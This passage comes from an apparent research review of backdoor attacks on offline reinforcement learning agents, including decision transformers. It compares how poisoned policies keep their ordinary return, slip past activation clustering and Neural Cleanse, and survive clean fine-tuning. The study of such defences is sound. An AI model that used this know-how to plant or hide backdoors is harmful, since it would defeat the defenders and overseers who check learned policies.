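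Dataset size may also explain why *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* found the opposite, with RIQL well ahead of the decision transformer. That study used the full datasets, while the later one mostly used a tenth or a hundredth of the trajectories.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the decision transformer's resistance to errors comes from its network. They put that network in place of the policy networks of RIQL and UWMSG, a value-based learner that gives less weight to data it is uncertain about, and kept the value networks unchanged. RIQL improved considerably, most of all on the hand tasks. UWMSG did not, and Xu and colleagues suggest this was because values are difficult to learn. Some of the decision transformer's resistance therefore seems to come from its network and can be transferred to a value-based learner, but a better network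 does not seem to help when the learner's value estimates are wrong.

### Why resistance to noise is not resistance to a trigger

Random errors tend to cancel out, and a backdoor depends on errors that do not. A network trained with squared error learns the average of the actions recorded in similar situations. If the correct action is 0.8 and noise turns three recordings of it into 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, the average is still 0.8. In general, for noise $\eta$ with an average of zero,

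$$\mathbb{E}[a + \eta \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[a \mid s]$$

An attacker instead gives every triggered example the same wrong action. If the network can recognize the trigger, the average action in triggered states is simply the target:

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid s + \delta] = a^\dagger$$

A learner that is good at picking up regularities in its data will ignore the noise, which can help a developer, but it will also learn the trigger, which can help an attacker.

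Of these tests, adversarial changes to actions are the closest to a backdoor, because the errors all lean towards low value and do not cancel out. The decision transformer, like behaviour cloning, copies whatever actions the data contain. Its lead over RIQL shrank from 10.5 points under random noise to 2.9 under adversarial changes, and on the Kitchen tasks it scored 5.4 against RIQL's 8.0.

Another problem is that the scores measure how well the agent performs in ordinary conditions. For a backdoored policy, this corresponds to BTP, not to the chance that the trigger works, so the attacker wants a high score too.

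Xu and colleagues went on to build a sturdier version, the Robust Decision Transformer, which raised the average score under adversarial changes to actions from 22.1 to 45.3. One of its changes reduces the weight of any recorded action that the model predicts badly. If the prediction misses by a distance $d$, the weight is

$$w = e^{-\beta d^2}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a miss of 0.2 keeps 96% of its weight and a miss of 2 keeps about 2%. This could weaken a backdoor whose target action is far from normal behaviour, such as the all-ones target, which has worked best so far. But if the trigger is easy to recognize, the model may learn early on to predict the target, making the miss small and restoring the poisoned examples to full weight. The experiments included no triggers, so they do not show which effect would be stronger.

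### How well the backdoor hides

The simplest check on a downloaded or newly trained policy is to measure its ordinary return, and on average backdoored learners of both kinds pass it. Policies attacked with TrojanTO kept 0.914 of the clean return, and Gong and colleagues report an average loss of 3.4% across their nine learners. There are exceptions on both sides. Zhao and colleagues found that CQL returned 951 on Hopper after poisoning with Baffle, about half of what it returned after CS-GBA. When they doubled CS-GBA's poisoning budget to 10%, the return fell similarly, to 937.

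A second check, activation clustering, examines activity inside the network. A defender feeds the model a mixture of clean and triggered inputs and records the activity of its last hidden layer for each one. The defender then reduces each record to three numbers, sorts the records into two groups and treats the smaller group as triggered if it contains less than 35% of them. This works only if the trigger changes the activity more than ordinary differences between inputs do.

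How well activation clustering detected Baffle varied with the learner. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged inputs that really are triggered with the share of triggered inputs that it finds, averaged 0.14 on Hopper, 0.06 on HalfCheetah, 0.21 on Walker2d and 0.42 in the driving task. A perfect detector scores 1. In the driving task it scored 1.0 for CQL, 0.94 for IQL and 0.92 for TD3+BC, but it found no triggered inputs for BCQ and BEAR on the same poisoned images. On Walker2d it scored 0.82 for CQL and 0.08 for TD3+BC.

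Gong and colleagues attribute the better results in driving to the trigger, a white patch that differs sharply from the pixels around it. The patch cannot explain why results varied between learners on the same task, since they all trained on the same trigger. Differences between learners must also affect how visible the poison is inside the network, although no type of learner was easy to inspect on every task.

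Activation clustering found nothing on the decision transformer. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the model's mix of token types. Its representations of returns-to-go, states and actions differ far more from one another than a triggered state differs from a clean one, so a method that looks for two groups will sort by token type and miss the trigger. If this explanation is right, the failure is partly due to how sequence models work. A defender could try to avoid it by comparing only the activations at state positions.

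Gong and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small input pattern that forces a model towards one particular output. It found a trigger in only two of 36 agents, nine for each of four tasks. They point out that their backdoor has no single target output to search for. TrojanTO always forces the same action, so this explanation would not apply to it.

Defences that change the model or its input have done little better. Dai and colleagues tried pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem unnecessary for ordinary inputs, and state projection, which strips from each observation whatever does not fit the patterns in clean data. Both damaged the decision transformer's ordinary behaviour. Gong and colleagues found that a recent defence designed for reinforcement learning reduced the attack's damage without removing it. For behaviour cloning on Hopper, it raised the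 triggered return from 911 to 1,502, still far below the 3,544 that the agent earned without the trigger. On HalfCheetah, however, it lowered the triggered return from 3,168 to 2,964.

### Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning

The two sets of experiments differ most in the effect of further training on clean data. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned agents on the clean steps that the poison had replaced, for a tenth of the original training time. With a trigger every 20 steps, the average return rose by 3.4% on Hopper, 8.1% on HalfCheetah and 1.2% in driving, and fell by 0.9% on Walker2d, so the backdoors remained almost intact. Dai and colleagues nearly removed the backdoor from the decision transformer by fine-tuning it on clean data.

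The architecture may not explain this result, because the two experiments also used different attacks. Baffle's poisoned data is present throughout training, so the network learns its ordinary behaviour and its response to the trigger together. TrojanTO adds the response to a model that has already been trained. Its altered weights probably stay close to the clean ones, and more training on clean data may pull them back.

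The measures also differ, and a policy loses an exact action more easily than a harmful tendency. For example, if the target is 1, the tolerance is 0.1 and fine-tuning shifts the triggered output from 0.98 to 0.85, ASR would fall from 100% to zero, although the robot would still make nearly the same damaging movement. A return-based measure would hardly change.

The training objective is of limited help in explaining which learners keep a backdoor after fine-tuning on clean data. Clean data contain no triggered states, so they do not directly teach either kind of learner the right response to a trigger. Whether the learner estimates values or copies actions, fine-tuning can remove a backdoor only as a side effect of changing weights that the backdoor also depends on. Gong and colleagues did fine-tune behaviour cloning, which copies actions as the decision transformer does, but the published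 averages do not separate its results from those of the other eight learners.

The type of attack is therefore the more likely explanation, though the network may play some part. A decision transformer that learned its backdoor from poisoned data over a full training run might keep it through fine-tuning, as Baffle's victims did. The *UBA-ORL* results are another reason not to rely on clean-up. Retraining a model from scratch without certain data is normally the most thorough way to remove that data's influence, but in those tests it made the backdoor stronger because the deleted episodes had been suppressing it.
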